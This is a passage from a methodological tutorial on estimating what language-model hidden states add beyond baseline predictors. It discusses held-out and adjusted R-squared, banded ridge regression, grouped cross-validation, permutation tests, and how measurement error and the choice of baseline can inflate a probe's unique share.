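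The table in this study reports the baseline's R-squared and each joint model's R-squared, the gain, the weight with its standard error, and the original and corrected p-values. It omits the R-squared of each surprisal measure alone, which would let readers calculate the shared variance, and an interval for the gain, which would show how large an effect is consistent with the data. For the measure with the largest gain, the weight's standard error suggests an upper limit of about 0.04 on the gain, so the data rule out a large contribution but not a modest one.

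Each surprisal measure also entered the regression separately. In the fixed sentence, the three models' measures correlated only moderately (0.49 to 0.53), so several of them together might add more than any one does alone. Testing all six together against the baseline would settle this without a correction for six comparisons.

### Choosing between probes instead of combining them

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared probes trained on sparse autoencoder features with several baselines without fitting a joint model. They used 113 binary classification datasets and Gemma-2-9B. The baselines were five methods trained on the model's hidden states, ranging from logistic regression to small neural networks. For each dataset, they chose the baseline with the highest validation AUC and recorded its test AUC, then repeated the choice with the sparse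 autoencoder probes included. The change in test AUC measures what a practitioner gains from having those probes as an option.

With ample, balanced data, the procedure chose a sparse autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average test performance fell slightly. Average performance also did not improve when training examples were scarce or one class was rare. When the training data was mislabelled or the test data differed from it, the validation data would have been misleading, so Kantamneni and colleagues compared single probes directly. Logistic regression on the hidden states did better overall in both cases.

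A further experiment shows how much such results depend on the strength of the baselines. On 19.6 percent of datasets, probes that used sparse autoencoder features from all tokens beat baselines that used only the last token. When the baselines could also use all tokens, the share fell to 8.7 percent.

The design answers a practical question well, but it doesn't estimate a unique share, because choosing the better of two probes discards any information that only the other one captures. In the earlier part-of-speech example, the better probe labels 96 of 100 words correctly, while the joint probe labels all 100 correctly. Kantamneni and colleagues' result therefore shows that replacing the best baseline with a sparse autoencoder probe rarely improves performance. It doesn't show whether combining the two would help, although large gains seem unlikely because the autoencoder's features are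 computed from the hidden states that the baselines already receive.

### What a complete table contains

For the three-set example, a complete table could look like this, with invented intervals:

| Predictors | R² alone | Unique share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface features (A) | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.00 to 0.04 |
| Text embedding (B) | 0.35 | 0.04 | 0.02 to 0.06 |
| Both baselines (A and B) | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.04 to 0.10 |
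| Hidden states (H) | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.13 to 0.21 |
| Joint model (A, B and H) | 0.57 | | |

Papers leave out the row for both baselines more often than any other. Readers need it to calculate the unique share of the hidden states, even if they know each baseline's score. They can also use it to work out that the hidden states share 0.40 + 0.50 − 0.57 = 0.33 with the baselines as a whole. If a note added R²(A,H) and R²(B,H), readers could reconstruct all seven parts and any Shapley share.

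The interval should be for the unique share, which is the difference between 0.57 and 0.40. Separate intervals around those two values are less useful because both regressions predict the same sentences and tend to do badly on the same ones. Much of that shared error cancels in the difference, so the difference can be clearly positive even if the separate intervals overlap. Bootstrapping, which recalculates the difference on resampled data, can provide the interval.

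The table also needs to show how the study treated negative scores. Shimizu and colleagues set them to zero, reasoning that negative variance has no interpretation, but this can change the partition. If the baseline scores −0.03 on held-out data and the joint model scores 0.04, the gain is 0.07 before this step and 0.04 after it. For electrodes or targets that nothing can predict, scores scatter around zero, and setting the negative ones to zero makes their average positive.

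Finally, the paper should state how many tests were run and how the results were corrected for multiple testing. A study that tests 32 layers against A, against B and against both makes 96 comparisons. With a threshold of 0.05, about five would be significant by chance if the hidden states added nothing. Under the Holm correction, the smallest of the 96 p-values has to be below 0.05/96, or about 0.0005. This is strict because neighboring layers have similar hidden states, so the tests partly repeat each other. Permutation methods can account for this similarity. A simpler solution is to choose the layer on separate data and then test it once, against all baselines together.

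## What goes wrong when hidden states have thousands of dimensions?

The tables so far are based on the assumption that adding predictors never makes a regression predict worse. For least squares, this is always true on the sentences used for fitting, but it often fails on new sentences, especially when a study adds thousands of numbers from a hidden state to a handful of cues. The unique share of the hidden states can then be negative.

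An error in the joint model's score affects every part of the partition. If the score is 0.10 too low, both unique shares are 0.10 too low and the shared variance is 0.10 too high. A badly fitted joint model therefore makes the baseline and the hidden states appear to share more explained variance than they do.

### In-sample, adjusted and held-out R-squared

Suppose two cues explain 0.40 of the variance in the ratings of 1,000 sentences, and a researcher adds 500 random numbers per sentence in place of hidden states. Least squares gives each random number a weight that fits some of the remaining error by chance. Each number removes about a thousandth of that error, so 500 of them remove about half. On new sentences, the same weights only add noise to the predictions. The table gives the expected scores if the random numbers are normally distributed.

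| Predictors | In-sample R² | Adjusted R² | Held-out R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two cues | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Two cues and 500 random numbers | 0.70 | 0.40 | −0.21 |
| Apparent unique share of the random numbers | 0.30 | 0.00 | −0.61 |

Adjusted R-squared corrects the in-sample score for the number of predictors, p, and the number of observations, n:

adjusted R² = 1 − (1 − R²) × (n − 1) / (n − p − 1)

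Here adjusted R² equals 1 − 0.30 × 999/497, or about 0.40. Legendre (2008), in *Studying beta diversity*, recommends calculating every part of a partition from adjusted values and treating negative parts as zero. He describes the adjusted value as unbiased, but Karch (2020), in *Improving on Adjusted R-Squared*, shows that it is slightly too low in small samples. In simulations with up to ten predictors, it was as much as 0.05 too low with 10 observations and almost exact with 150.

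Adjusted R-squared estimates how much variance the best possible weights would explain in the whole population, while held-out R-squared measures how much the fitted weights explain in new data. In the example, only the adjusted value is right about the random numbers. However, probing studies can rarely use adjusted R-squared. Its formula requires more sentences than predictors, so it is undefined for 4,000 sentences and a hidden state of 4,096 numbers. It also assumes that the weights are fitted by least squares and that the sentences are independent. Held-out R-squared has none of these requirements, as long as the study controls overfitting and splits the data sensibly.

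### One penalty for two sets

The usual protection against overfitting is ridge regression, which minimizes the squared error plus a penalty on large weights:

squared error + λ × (sum of squared weights)

A larger λ pulls the weights closer to zero. Dupré la Tour, Eickenberg and colleagues (2022), in *Feature-space selection with banded ridge regression*, explain that the penalty amounts to adding λ to numbers (eigenvalues) that measure how much the predictors vary in each direction. For standardized, uncorrelated predictors, all of these numbers equal n, so:

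ridge weight = least-squares weight × n / (n + λ)

With 1,000 sentences, a ridge penalty of 1,000 halves every weight. Hidden states often need a penalty this strong because they contain so many predictors. A baseline of two cues needs almost no penalty, but ordinary ridge regression applies the same one to the cues and the hidden states.

Multiplying a prediction by s changes its R-squared by a factor of 2s − s², which is 0.75 when s is one half. If the joint model halves the baseline's prediction, a baseline with an R-squared of 0.40 on its own contributes only 0.30. If the hidden states contribute another 0.15, the joint model scores 0.45. Subtracting the baseline's 0.40 leaves a unique share of 0.05 instead of 0.15, and the unique share would be negative if the hidden states contributed less than 0.10.

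Also applying the strong penalty to the baseline-only regression would fix this example, but it can create the opposite error. Suppose the baseline is one cue with an R-squared of 0.40, and H consists of nine exact copies of it. Under the penalty of 1,000, the cue alone scores 0.30. The joint model spreads the weight over ten identical predictors, which keeps the squared weights small. The total weight is 10,000/11,000 of its least-squares value, and the score is 0.397. H appears to add about 0.10, although it contains only copies of the baseline. The penalty should therefore be chosen separately for each regression, as Guo and colleagues did.

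The joint model still has one penalty for two very different feature sets. According to *Neural encoding of linguistic features during natural sentence reading*, most earlier brain studies that combined feature sets used a single penalty. Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, avoided a single penalty because ordinary ridge regression can be biased against small feature sets.

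### Banded ridge regression

Banded ridge regression gives each set its own penalty:

squared error + λ_B × (sum of squared baseline weights) + λ_H × (sum of squared hidden-state weights)

With λ_B = 1 and λ_H = 1,000, the baseline in the example keeps 1,000/1,001 of its weight and contributes its full 0.40. A researcher can apply separate penalties with ordinary ridge regression software by dividing all values in each set by the square root of that set's penalty, joining the sets, and fitting the regression with a penalty of 1.

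Choosing the penalties takes more work. *Predictor Construction Can Reverse Multimodal Neural Contrasts* (2026) tries 18 values per set, which gives 324 combinations for two sets and would give 5,832 for three. Dupré la Tour and colleagues consider a full grid impractical beyond three or four sets and provide faster search methods in a free Python package, Himalaya.

Banded ridge regression can also effectively drop a feature set by giving it a very large penalty. If the hidden states add nothing, the joint model then reduces to the baseline model, and the unique share is close to zero instead of clearly negative. In simulations by Dupré la Tour and colleagues, ordinary ridge regression overfitted useless feature sets, while the banded version effectively dropped them and predicted best.

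The same paper introduces the product measure, a way to split the joint R-squared that is easy to confuse with unique shares. It multiplies each weight by its predictor's correlation with the target and adds up the products within each set. The products 0.280 and 0.133 in the earlier worked example are values of this measure, and they include shared variance. *Human and Machine Annotations Predict Brain Responses to Naturalistic Movies Across Development* (2026) uses a version adapted to held-out data. The product measure needs only one regression, so it is practical for 20 sets, but it does not measure what a set adds to the others.

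### Fewer dimensions

Another remedy is to shrink H before the regression. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which the hidden states vary most, and the researcher might keep the top 50 instead of all 4,096 dimensions. The result then applies only to those 50 components, and it may understate what the full hidden state adds if the target depends on a discarded direction with little variance. *Reason to Play* (2026) keeps the same number of components for every model it compares, so that a model with larger hidden states gets no advantage from their size alone.

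Researchers should compute the principal components from the training sentences only. Including the test sentences usually does limited damage, because principal component analysis ignores the target. Selecting dimensions by their correlation with the target is much riskier. If a researcher uses all 1,000 sentences to pick the 20 of 4,096 dimensions that correlate best with the target, and cross-validates afterwards, the held-out R-squared will be around 0.15 even if all the dimensions are random noise.

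### Stacking

Lin, Naselaris and colleagues (2024), in *Stacked regressions and structured variance partitioning for interpretable brain maps*, fit a separate ridge regression for each set, with its own penalty, instead of one joint regression. They then combine the predictions in a weighted average, choosing the weights from predictions for training examples left out when fitting the individual regressions.

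They tested this on fMRI scans of people looking at photographs, using seven layers of an image-recognition network as the feature sets. At the 2,000 best-predicted points in one person's brain, the stacked prediction always beat the best single layer. A ridge regression on all layers at once often did worse than the best single layer. In simulations where the true unique share was known, stacking usually estimated it more accurately, except when a set contributed very little.

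The weighted average is poorly suited to partitioning because its weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1. Suppose the baseline and the hidden states explain 0.40 and 0.30 of the variance and their predictions are uncorrelated. A proper joint model would add the two predictions and explain 0.70. The best weighted average explains only 0.53, which cuts the unique share of the hidden states from 0.30 to 0.13. Stacking also can't detect suppression, since a suppressor predicts nothing on its own.

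Lin and colleagues suggest including the prediction from the regression on all sets in the average, which largely solves both problems when that regression fits well. For two or three sets, banded ridge regression is more direct because it estimates the joint model itself.

Feghhi and colleagues used a third correction in some analyses. When a regression on fewer sets scored higher than the joint model, they took the higher score. This prevents most negative shares, but the maximum of several noisy test scores tends to be too high. Using training data to choose between the regressions would avoid that bias.

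### Related sentences and the choice of layer

Suppose the 4,000 rated sentences of the running example come from 200 reviews, and differences between reviews that the cues don't capture account for 0.20 of the variance in the ratings. A random split puts sentences from the same review in both the training and test data. Hidden states encode names, products and habits of style that identify a review, so a probe can learn each review's average rating and apply it to the test sentences. Sentence length and positive words can't identify a review, so the unique share of the hidden states may be inflated by up to 0.20. This gain would disappear on new reviews. Choosing penalties by cross-validation doesn't help if the folds were also split at random.

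Feghhi and colleagues measured how large this effect can be by reanalyzing fMRI scans of people reading short passages, a dataset that earlier studies had split at random by sentence. The early and late layers of GPT-2 XL predicted the scans best with random splits, but the middle layers did best when whole passages were held out. Across layers, scores from the two kinds of split correlated at −0.93 in one experiment and −0.76 in the other.

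They then built predictors without any linguistic content. Each passage had its own block of numbers, and neighboring sentences in a passage had similar values. With random splits, these predictors outperformed GPT-2 XL and accounted for 82 and 63 percent of the variance it explained. The predictors could not have helped on a new passage, because its block would be all zeros in the training data.

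Choosing the best layer on the test data also favors the hidden states. If 32 layers have the same true score and their estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.01, the highest estimate will be about 0.02 too high on average. Neighboring layers tend to have similar errors, which reduces the bias. The baseline has no layers to choose from, so this bias raises only the hidden states' score.

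Feghhi and colleagues chose layers by their out-of-sample scores. This favors GPT-2 XL, so it biases the results against their conclusion that simple features explain most of its success. Kolling and Toneva (2026), in *Decomposing Brain-LLM Alignment with Interpretable Semantic Representations*, avoid this bias by using one middle layer, chosen based on earlier research.

### The procedure step by step

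1. Decide what counts as a group, such as a topic, document or speaker. Assign whole groups to folds, and use the same folds for every regression.
2. Set one fold aside for testing. Calculate means, standard deviations and principal components from the remaining folds only.
3. Divide these remaining folds into inner folds, again by group. Use them to choose the penalties, the number of components and the layer. Choose the penalties separately for each regression.
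4. Refit the baseline, the hidden-state probe and the joint model on all the training data, and predict the ratings in the test fold.
5. For every test sentence, subtract the joint model's squared error from the baseline's. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until every fold has been the test fold.
6. Add up these differences over all folds and divide by the squared error of guessing the training average. The result is the unique R-squared of the hidden states.
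7. Draw whole groups at random with replacement, recalculate the unique share, and repeat this a few thousand times to get an interval.

Step 6 subtracts errors within each fold but calculates one R-squared for all folds together. The more common method is to calculate R-squared in each fold and average the results. Hawinkel and colleagues found that this average is too low when the signal is weak or the sample is small, particularly if each fold's own variance is the denominator. Combining the errors first gave an unbiased result in their simulations with one predictor. The differences between folds are still worth checking, because a gain that comes from a single fold may depend on a few unusual documents.

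The bootstrap in step 7 should resample whole reviews rather than single sentences. If the error differences correlate at 0.1 within reviews of 20 sentences, resampling single sentences gives an interval that is too narrow by a factor of about 1.7. Resampling whole reviews still gives a somewhat narrow interval, because it reuses the same fitted probes and ignores how they would change with other training data. When Hawinkel and colleagues refitted their models for each bootstrap sample, some common intervals were still too narrow with 1,000 predictors and a strong signal. Their preferred standard error, based on nested cross-validation, performed better.

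### Permutation tests

A permutation test shuffles part of the data many times and checks how often a gain as large as the real one appears. To test a unique share, the shuffling must break the link between the hidden states and the ratings but keep the link between the baseline and the ratings.

Shuffling the ratings breaks their link to the cues as well as to the hidden states. In the example with 500 random numbers, the in-sample gain from noise is 0.30 with the real ratings but about 0.50 with shuffled ones, because the cues no longer explain any of the variance and leave more for the noise to fit. The test would then compare the real gain with a distribution that is too high and could miss a true effect.

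Shuffling the hidden states among the sentences keeps the baseline's link to the ratings but removes the overlap between the hidden states and the baseline, which can make a spurious gain look significant. For example, the nine copies of a cue seemed to add 0.10 only because they matched the cue. Shuffled copies would not match it, so they would not reproduce the gain.

Legendre recommends permuting residuals to test unique parts. In one version, the researcher regresses the ratings on the baseline, shuffles the residuals, and adds them back to the baseline's predictions. This creates artificial ratings that keep their relationship with the baseline but have no further connection to the hidden states. The researcher then refits the baseline and the joint model to the artificial ratings and records the gain. If the sentences come in groups, the researcher should keep each group's residuals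 together when shuffling.

Legendre adds that the shared part cannot be tested, but Kolling and Toneva report significance for it. They moved blocks of predictions out of alignment with the brain recordings 1,000 times and recalculated the partition each time. This breaks the link between every set and the recordings, so it tests whether the scores could arise if nothing predicted the recordings. For the unique parts, that is a weaker test than whether one set improves prediction beyond the other.

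On held-out data, a gain can also be statistically significant and negative. Hawinkel and colleagues point out that useless predictors have an expected R-squared below zero, so the shuffled scores do not center on zero. The 500 random numbers lowered the score by 0.61 on average. Real hidden states that lowered it by only 0.30 would score higher than almost every shuffle. They would contain some information about the target that the baseline lacks, but adding them would still make the predictions worse. Studies should therefore report the size of the gain and its interval alongside the p-value from such a test.

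### Squared correlations are not R-squared

Some studies, including Kolling and Toneva's, correlate the predictions with the target on held-out data, square the correlations, and subtract the squared values. For least squares, the squared correlation equals R-squared on the fitting data, but the two can differ on new data because errors in the predictions' scale or average level don't affect correlation.

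Suppose a probe's predictions correlate at 0.5 with the ratings. When the predictions are scaled to minimize squared error, R-squared and the squared correlation are both 0.25. Doubling the predictions' standard deviation from there lowers R-squared to 0, and tripling it lowers R-squared to −0.75, but the squared correlation stays at 0.25.

This matters for a partition because held-out R-squared values all have the same denominator, so a difference of 0.15 between two of them means the squared error fell by 15 percent of the variance. A difference between squared correlations doesn't mean this, because computing each correlation in effect rescales the predictions to fit the test data. Dupré la Tour and colleagues use R-squared instead of correlations because it can be divided between sets of features.

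Squaring also turns a negative correlation into a positive share of variance. If the baseline's predictions correlate with the target at −0.1 and the joint model's at 0.1, both squares are 0.01, so the hidden states seem to add nothing even though they changed the correlation from negative to positive. Squared correlations average above zero even for targets that no probe can predict. Han, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, keep the sign by multiplying each correlation by its absolute value. Negative correlations then no longer count as positive shares, but the measure still doesn't reflect errors of scale.

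The two measures are often close when there is plenty of training data and the penalties are well chosen. Researchers who want to compare their results with earlier correlations can report both measures, but should calculate the partition from held-out R-squared.

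## How does the choice of baseline decide the result?

Even with well-chosen penalties and clean test data, the hidden states get credit in the joint model for anything about the target that the baseline should capture but doesn't. A baseline can also be so strong that no hidden state could add to it, however well the language model represents the target. Better regression methods don't solve either problem, because both come from the choice of B.

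### Confounds measured with error

Researchers put suspected confounds (variables related to both H and T) in the baseline, but often measure them only roughly. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, show the problem with simulated data on ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools, which both rise on hot days. Sales and deaths correlate at 0.49 over 120 days. Controlling for the recorded temperature brings the correlation to −0.02, as it should, but controlling for people's ratings of how hot the day felt only lowers it to 0.33. Ice cream sales appeared to predict deaths beyond the heat ratings in 92 percent of 10,000 repetitions.

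The heat ratings have a reliability of 0.40, meaning that 40 percent of their variance reflects the temperature and the rest is error. A word list in a probing study can have the same weakness. Suppose positive wording correlates at 0.6 with the readers' ratings and at 0.7 with a direction H, and H has no other connection to the ratings. H and T then correlate at 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. The baseline, B, is a list of positive words. It misses some words and wrongly counts others, so it measures positive wording with a reliability of 0.7. Its correlation with positive wording is the square root of 0.7, or 0.837, which gives:

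correlation of B and T = 0.6 × 0.837 = 0.502

correlation of B and H = 0.7 × 0.837 = 0.586

unique H = (0.42 − 0.502 × 0.586)² / (1 − 0.586²) = 0.126² / 0.657 = 0.024

The correct value is zero, because H contains nothing about the ratings except positive wording. The false share depends on the reliability of the baseline:

| Reliability of the baseline | Apparent unique share of H |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.000 |
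| 0.9 | 0.003 |
| 0.8 | 0.012 |
| 0.7 | 0.024 |
| 0.5 | 0.058 |
| 0.3 | 0.101 |

Collecting more sentences makes a false positive more likely, because more data reduces sampling error but not the error in the word list. The estimate therefore converges on 0.024 instead of zero. The regression weight of H is typically about 1.8 standard errors from zero with 100 sentences, just short of the usual threshold for significance, but 5.8 with 1,000 sentences and 11.6 with 4,000. Westfall and Yarkoni calculate that a study with 30,000 observations and true correlations of only 0.2 would report a false effect 25 percent of the time if its measures had a reliability of 0.8, and 76 percent of the time if they had a reliability of 0.4, compared with a nominal rate of 5 percent.

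They also find that false positives are most common at moderate reliabilities and become rare again when reliability is close to zero, because very noisy measures of both predictors leave no correlation to detect. In the table above, only the baseline is noisy, so the false share keeps growing as reliability falls.

The 0.024 is a real improvement over this word list, so someone who only wants good predictions can use the direction. But it doesn't show that the direction adds anything to positive wording itself. Random error in the ratings, by contrast, does not create a false unique share. It shrinks every correlation with T by the same factor, so a true unique share of zero stays at zero.

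Two sets can each have a unique share even if they are noisy measures of the same thing, so it is a mistake to infer from their unique shares that they measure different things. If a word list and a direction both measure positive wording with a reliability of 0.8, and positive wording correlates at 0.5 with the ratings, each has a unique share of 0.022. Westfall and Yarkoni find that with 300 observations, both shares would be significant more than 65 percent of the time.

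### Baselines with the wrong functional form

Even a perfectly measured baseline can inflate the hidden states' unique share if the regression uses it in the wrong form. Suppose the target T is the squared distance of a sentence's length from the average length, and lengths are spread symmetrically around the average. Very short and very long sentences both have high values of T, so the best straight line through the data is flat, and a linear baseline of sentence length has an R-squared of zero. If one number in the hidden states tracks the squared distance, a linear probe has an R-squared of 1. The hidden states' unique share is then 1, even though the target depends only on sentence length. Adding the squared distance to the baseline reduces that share to zero.

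Milder cases are easier to overlook. If lengths are normally distributed and T is 0.8 times the standardized length plus 0.6 times its standardized square, the linear baseline explains 0.64 of the variance. Adding hidden states that contain the square would still raise R-squared by 0.36, even though the baseline looks strong. The same happens when T depends on a combination of cues, such as a negation next to a positive word, and the baseline only adds the cues' separate effects.

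A more flexible baseline model, such as boosted trees, can find nonlinear effects and interactions without the researcher having to specify them. Many researchers would still keep the probe on the hidden states linear, because a flexible probe might compute the target itself. But if the baseline uses trees and the joint model is linear, the difference between their scores reflects the change of method as well as the addition of H. Hewitt and colleagues use one family of probe for both models, which avoids this problem.

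In the running example, linear regressions gave an R-squared of 0.40 for the two cues and 0.55 for the joint model, so the unique share was 0.15. Suppose boosted trees raise the R-squared for the cues to 0.46. Subtracting this from 0.55 gives 0.09, but the joint model did not include the nonlinear patterns that the trees found, so 0.09 is probably too low. It is better to add the trees' prediction to the baseline as another predictor and run linear regressions with and without H. If the R-squared is then 0.58 with H and 0.46 without it, the unique share is 0.12. The prediction for each sentence should come from trees that were not trained on that sentence, because otherwise the regression will give the prediction too much weight.

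Garg's results for Othello-GPT show the effect on a real network. In classifying squares as black, white or empty, the disc-placement baseline reached an accuracy of 0.80 with boosted trees and 0.76 with a linear model, while the linear probe reached 0.745. On Garg's scale, where 0 matches the baseline and 1 is a perfect score, the probe scored −0.30 against the trees and −0.07 against the linear model. The probe did worse than both baselines, but it looks much worse against the trees, partly because they can combine features in ways the probe can't.

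*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) avoids the mixture by using the same kind of classifier, data splits and accuracy measure for its text baseline as for its probes. For three of the five language models, the probes beat weighted word counts at most layers. Using the same classifier makes the comparison fair but, as the paper acknowledges, does not remove every correlation with wording. Word counts omit word order, for example.

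### Baselines that are too strong

A baseline is most clearly too strong when it contains the label. If some of the rated texts end with "nine out of ten", word counts can pick up the rating, and no hidden state can add much. The comparison still shows whether these texts can test the claim. Garg found this problem in conversations where role-played users were supposed to reveal their age, gender or education. Word patterns alone predicted age with an accuracy of 0.98, the same as the published probe. Garg concludes that such data can neither establish nor rule out that the language model forms a picture of its user.

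Computing the baseline from the target causes a similar problem that is harder to see. Suppose each sentence has a true positivity with a variance of 1, each reader's rating adds independent error with a variance of 5, and T is the average rating of ten readers. A direction that represents positivity perfectly has an R-squared of 0.67, because the other third of the variance in T is reader error. If the baseline is the average rating of five different readers, its R-squared is 0.33 and the direction adds 0.33. If the baseline is the average rating of five of the same ten readers, it shares some of the error in T, so its R-squared is 0.75 and the direction adds only 0.08.

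With this baseline, the unique share measures how much the direction helps to predict the other five readers' ratings. That may be worth knowing, but it is a poor test of whether the language model represents positivity. Other baselines of this kind are more useful. For example, a baseline that records only whether a rating is above or below average explains 64 percent of the variance in normally distributed ratings. Any further variance that the hidden states explain shows that they distinguish degrees of positivity, not just positive from negative.

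Researchers can also control for something that the hidden states produce. Suppose a language model writes a reply, readers rate how friendly it is, and a probe predicts their rating from a hidden state computed before the reply. A baseline made from the words of the reply would account for most of the probe's success, because the hidden state affects the rating through those words. Statisticians call this over-controlling. The remaining share shows whether the hidden state helps predict the rating beyond what the reply's words can, but a share of zero doesn't mean that the hidden state had no effect on the rating.

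An embedding from another trained language model is the most debatable baseline. It may well contain the same knowledge as the hidden states, which would leave them no unique share. The comparison tests whether the information is particular to one model, and an engineer can use it to check whether an encoder that needs little compute could replace access to the hidden states. But it can't show whether the model under study represents positivity, because the embedding captures far more than the simple cues that the study was meant to exclude.

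### Declaring a baseline or using the strongest one

Two opposing rules exist for choosing a baseline. Garg recommends deriving it from the scientific question before looking at any probe scores. A researcher who changes the baseline after seeing the scores also changes the question being tested, and can keep trying baselines until one gives the desired result.

*Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) treats baselines as part of the definition of what a study measures. It tests whether a language model's hidden states, before the model chooses a path in a symbolic environment, contain the path it will not choose. If there are few options, a probe might identify the chosen path and find the unchosen one by elimination, so "representing the unchosen path" means little until a baseline rules this out. Before running the final test, Sion registered a criterion for success and a baseline that received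 the text and the observed choice. On 293 pairs of cases, the probe reached a paired accuracy of 0.020 and the baseline reached 0.195, so the probe failed the test. Because the comparison was fixed in advance, Sion could not replace the baseline with an easier one.

The opposite rule is to use the strongest baseline available. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, applies this rule to probes that detect benchmark contamination, meaning that a model saw test questions during training. Such a probe learns to separate suspect questions from questions that the model probably never saw, and it will use any difference between the two sets. Braun therefore requires, as one control, the strongest classifier that a researcher can build from the surface differences between them. With a weaker classifier, the probe could do better just by using surface differences that the classifier missed, and its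 advantage would look like evidence that the model remembers the questions. In several widely used tests, the seen and unseen texts come from different periods, and Braun cites work in which a classifier without access to the model separated them well.

Each rule has a serious weakness. A researcher who declares the baseline in advance can still choose a weak one, and the hidden states will then get credit for simple cues. Requiring the strongest available baseline sets no limit on how powerful it can be, and a sufficiently powerful predictor given only the text could match the hidden states and reduce every unique share to zero. A probe's unique share would also shrink each time someone released a better text encoder, even though the hidden states had not changed.

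The two rules are easier to reconcile if we separate the information a baseline may use from how well it uses that information. The scientific question should decide what information the baseline gets. To test the claim that a language model does more than register word choice, the baseline should get the words of the sentence without their order. Within that limit, it should be as strong as possible, with a full vocabulary, enough training data and a flexible model. This rules out another language model's embedding, because it depends on word order, and a short word list, because it uses the permitted information badly.

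Keeping a weaker baseline in at least one version of the analysis also lets readers compare the results with earlier work. For this reason, Upadhye and Futrell's study of how long speakers take to say a word kept most of the control variables from a well-known earlier study. They then repeated the analysis with an added control for phrase boundaries, which were annotated in only some of the recordings. The main findings held, although some effects changed in size. Reporting both versions takes little extra work and shows how much the added control matters.

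### Checking the reliability of the baseline

A study can estimate how well its baseline measures the suspected confound. For a word list, the researcher can split the list at random into two halves and count how often the words in each half occur. If the two counts correlate at r, the reliability of the whole list is about 2r / (1 + r), so a correlation of 0.54 implies a reliability of 0.70. For human ratings, the researcher can compare two groups of raters in the same way.

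The partition can be corrected for measurement error in the baseline by dividing the baseline's correlations with T and H by the square root of its estimated reliability and recomputing the shares. In the first example, correcting for a reliability of 0.7 reduces the unique share of H from 0.024 to zero. If the reliability is unknown, Westfall and Yarkoni recommend repeating the analysis for a range of assumed values. The corrected share would be 0.014 for a reliability of 0.9 and 0.005 for 0.8. For 0.6 it would rise again to 0.011, but with a negative weight for H, because the correction would remove more than the confound contributed.

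In Westfall and Yarkoni's application, two questionnaires that both measure agreeableness each predicted drug use beyond the other only if their reliabilities were at least 0.92. The estimated reliabilities were 0.73 and 0.79, so the apparent separate contributions were not credible. The correction also makes small effects harder to detect. In their simulations with a strong confound, detecting a true partial correlation of 0.2 required about 200 observations with a perfectly reliable baseline, 400 with a reliability of 0.8, and 2,300 with a reliability of 0.4.

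High reliability does not guarantee that a baseline measures the right thing. *Does IQ Really Predict Job Performance?* describes a dispute over corrections for random error in research on intelligence tests. Critics object that the correction assumes the test measures the intended ability, which is what it should prove. Similarly, two halves of a word list can agree closely while both miss irony, and correcting for random error does not fix that omission.

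### Simulating hidden states that contain only the confound

A more general check is to run the whole analysis on artificial hidden states that are related to the target only through the confound. In the first example, the researcher would generate a value for positive wording for each sentence, then derive the rating, the word list and H from it separately, each with its own error, so that the correlations match those in the real data. The unique share of the artificial H over many runs is the false result that the analysis produces. Here it would average about 0.024, so a real share of 0.03 would be unconvincing. A false share of 0.15 would require a baseline with a reliability of only about 0.1, given the same correlations between positive wording, H and the ratings.

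Permuting residuals does not replace this simulation, because a permutation test assumes the baseline is measured without error. The false share of 0.024 would be significant under this test in any large sample.

A good simulation also includes cases with a real effect, to check that the method can detect it. *Everyone Was Right* (2026), which divides language models' representations of words into several components, tested its measure on 252,000 sets of artificial representations. When the component of interest was absent, the median estimate was zero and the method reported an effect in 5 percent of 6,300 runs. When the component made up 3 percent of the total, the median estimate was 3.2 percent and the method detected the component in all 900 runs.

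Simulations often expose errors in the decision rule itself. In a follow-up experiment, Sion used pairs of environments with different correct answers and planned to count a pair as a success only if the probe was right in both. A probe that has no information can still get both right half the time if it always gives different answers in the two environments, so it could easily have beaten the apparent chance level of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Sion found this problem in simulations before collecting the data and switched to counting each environment separately against a chance level of 0.50. The probe then scored 0.521, which was not significantly better than chance.

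The simulated baseline has to be as imperfect as the real one. In Braun's simulations without contamination, one obvious way of reporting a probe's advantage over its controls gave false positive rates between 0.03 and 0.99, depending on the size of the control set. Braun replaced it with a method that passed the simulations. But on real language models, the new method's correction for surface differences varied more from one data split to another than the significance test allowed for. Accounting for this variation raised the only significant p-value from 0.0075 to 0.0745. The simulations had missed the problem because their surface features were the actual cause of the differences between texts, while on real text such features are only a proxy for the cause. When Braun made the simulated features less accurate, the same problem appeared.

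### Adding baselines in order of strength

If a unique share comes from measurement error, it should shrink toward zero as the baseline improves. In the first example, adding a second word list of the same quality, with independent errors, lowers the apparent share of H from 0.024 to 0.009. A third lowers it to 0.005 and a fourth to 0.003. The share from a real contribution would level off above zero. Researchers can therefore add baselines one at a time, from weakest to strongest, and report the unique share at each step.

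Garg compares the Othello-GPT probes with three baselines. The first uses only the move number and the position of the square, the second adds information about the last few moves, and the third adds who last played on each square and when. When squares are labelled black, white or empty, the baselines reach accuracies of 0.62, 0.66 and 0.80. The linear probe reaches 0.745, so a study that used only the first two baselines would have reported an advantage for the probe that disappears with the third. When squares are labelled by whether the disc belongs to the player about to move, the baselines reach 0.62, 0.66 and 0.81, and the linear probe reaches 0.99. Its lead is 0.37 over the first baseline and 0.18 over the third, which is still large.

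In another of Garg's tests, adding features to the baseline only slightly reduced the probe's lead. A network called TabPFN received descriptions of molecules, and a probe on its hidden states predicted the energy of the highest occupied electron level with an R-squared of 0.555. A baseline of element counts and electric charge reached 0.378. Adding the molecule's size and shape, its dipole moment and three other physical properties raised the baseline to only 0.391, so the probe's lead fell from 0.177 to 0.164.

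Such a plateau is evidence only about the type of information the researcher has added. Five versions of a word list would also produce a plateau if the target depended on word order, because none of them records the order. In the molecule example, a predictor that also received the detailed distances between atoms had an R-squared of 0.628, compared with the probe's 0.555. The network had received the same distances in a compressed form, so the probe's lead over the simpler baselines shows that the hidden states kept some of this information, not that they contained anything beyond it.

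## How much can the input text alone predict, and how much is left to explain?

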